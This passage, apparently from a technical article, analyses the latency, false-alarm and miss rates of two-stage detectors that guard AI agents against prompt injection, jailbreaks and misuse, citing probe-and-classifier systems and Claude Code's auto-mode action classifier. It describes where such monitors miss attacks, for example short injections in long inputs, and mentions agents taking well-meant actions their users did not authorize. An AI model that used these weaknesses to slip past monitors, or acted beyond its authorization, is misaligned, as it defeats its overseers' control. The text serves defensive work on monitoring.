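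| DataSentinel | call to a language model | 1.45 s | – |
| Full guard models in the ESLD test | prefill and a written verdict | 0.171–0.365 s | – |
| ESLD | part of a guard's prefill | 0.049–0.087 s | – |
| MELON | second run of every step | – | asserted: double the cost |

JailGuard was the slowest detector in Wang and colleagues' test, at 12.4 seconds per input. It makes altered copies of an input and checks whether the model's responses to them differ, so it needs many model calls.

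A separate guard can check an email while the agent processes it, as long as the application holds back any tool call until the guard has finished. The guard then adds less delay than its full running time, but it still uses additional computing power.

### Two detectors in a row

A cheap detector can check every input and send only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate detector. The system then blocks an input only if both detectors flag it. If the two stages take $t_1$ and $t_2$, the mean delay on harmless inputs is

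$$t_1 + FPR_1 \times t_2$$

Suppose the first stage takes 2 ms and the second 800 ms. The table shows what happens if their errors are independent. In the last column, the first stage has a lower threshold, which raises its TPR to 99% and its FPR to 20%.

| | First stage only | Second stage only | Both | Both, lower first threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, harmless inputs | 2 ms | 800 ms | 42 ms | 162 ms |
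| FPR | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| TPR | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 89.1% |

The second stage adds 40 ms on average and removes 98% of the first stage's false alarms. If a company's agents read a million harmless tool results a day, the second stage would run for about 11 hours in total, compared with 222 hours if it checked every result.

The two stages together miss 14.5% of attacks, compared with 10% for the second stage alone, because an attack gets through if either stage misses it. Lowering the first stage's threshold removes most of this difference, but the second stage then has to check four times as many harmless inputs.

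The delay is also uneven. With the original threshold, 95% of harmless inputs take 2 ms and the other 5% take 802 ms. A task with 20 harmless tool results has about a 64% chance of at least one 802 ms delay, although the total delay averages only 0.84 seconds.

The choice of first stage matters because the second can't catch an attack it never receives. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long inputs, because it averaged its score over all the tokens. A probe that used the highest score from any window of ten tokens missed 3% of the long ones. A short prompt injection in a long tool result poses a similar problem, although the attacks in this study were not prompt injections.

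### When both detectors make the same mistakes

The combined FPR of 0.1% holds only if the two stages' false alarms are independent, which is often unrealistic. For example, a security newsletter that quotes an attack could easily trigger a false alarm in both.

The combined FPR is the first stage's FPR multiplied by the share of its false alarms that the second stage also flags. The results below use the original thresholds.

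| First-stage false alarms repeated by the second | Combined FPR | False alarms per million harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 40% (largest possible overlap) | 2% | 20,000 |

In the worst case, the first stage also flags every harmless input that the second would flag, so it saves time but prevents none of the second's false alarms. The combined TPR varies much less, from 85 to 90%, and is highest when both detectors miss the same attacks. An operator who assumes independence could therefore misjudge the false alarm rate by a factor of 20 but the TPR by only a few points.

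Two detectors that use different information may make fewer of the same mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on the model's hidden states with two separate classifiers, using jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around Claude's safety training. The two classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the better classifier's. This is a reason to pair a probe with a separate classifier, but the test used only jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show how often the two would raise the same false alarm.

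### Two-stage systems in use

The clearest figures on deployed two-stage detectors come from detecting misuse, not prompt injection. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built their system to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute per conversation as the second stage and passed about 10% of conversations to it. If the second stage used 1 unit of compute for each conversation it checked, the average across all conversations was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so reducing the second stage's compute would have saved little.

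The newer version uses a linear probe as its first stage, which adds almost no computation and passes 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. Average computation falls to about 0.055 units, consistent with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, slightly more than the earlier version's 0.036%. Testers found serious weaknesses less often than in any earlier version.

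The two stages don't both have to flag a conversation. The second stage's score is combined with the probe's:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a score of 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a slightly negative classifier score, which reduces the number of attacks missed at the second stage.

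Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested another arrangement, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes inputs with middling scores to a language model. When the probe sent 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower weighted error than either alone, though the margins of error are wide. One such combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. Google has deployed probes based on this work to detect cyber misuse in Gemini.

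Chaining two detectors doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms, because the second stage can flag inputs that the first would have allowed. In *CT0*'s test on harmful requests, the first stage took 8 ms and sent about 34% of inputs to the second. The second stage caught more of the harmful requests but also raised the false positive rate.

The range of scores that counts as uncertain has to match the first stage's threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that a wider range made little difference to accuracy in most of its tests. But for toxic text, the classifier's best threshold was 0.15 rather than about 0.5. The wider range sent most of those inputs to the slowest stage, and the average delay rose from 58.6 to 74.5 ms.

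Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage system closer to prompt injection detection. Claude Code is a coding agent, and auto mode checks its riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about that action before deciding. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's prefill.

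| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| FNR, 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| FNR, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As in the invented example, the second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. It repeated only about 5% of the first stage's false alarms. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from 52 cases, which give a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 30%.

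Anthropic tuned this classifier mainly to catch well-meant agent actions that the user didn't authorize. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so injected text can't influence it directly. A separate probe checks each tool result for injections and adds a warning if it finds one. Anthropic doesn't report the probe's error rates or how much delay it adds.

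Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, again without giving a figure. It also compares the classifier with a human reviewer, who would be a slower second stage. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

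The same report includes a test of indirect injections by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. But the average success rate was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection the probe and classifier add. The attacks had been optimized against an older model, Opus 4.7, not against these models or their safeguards.
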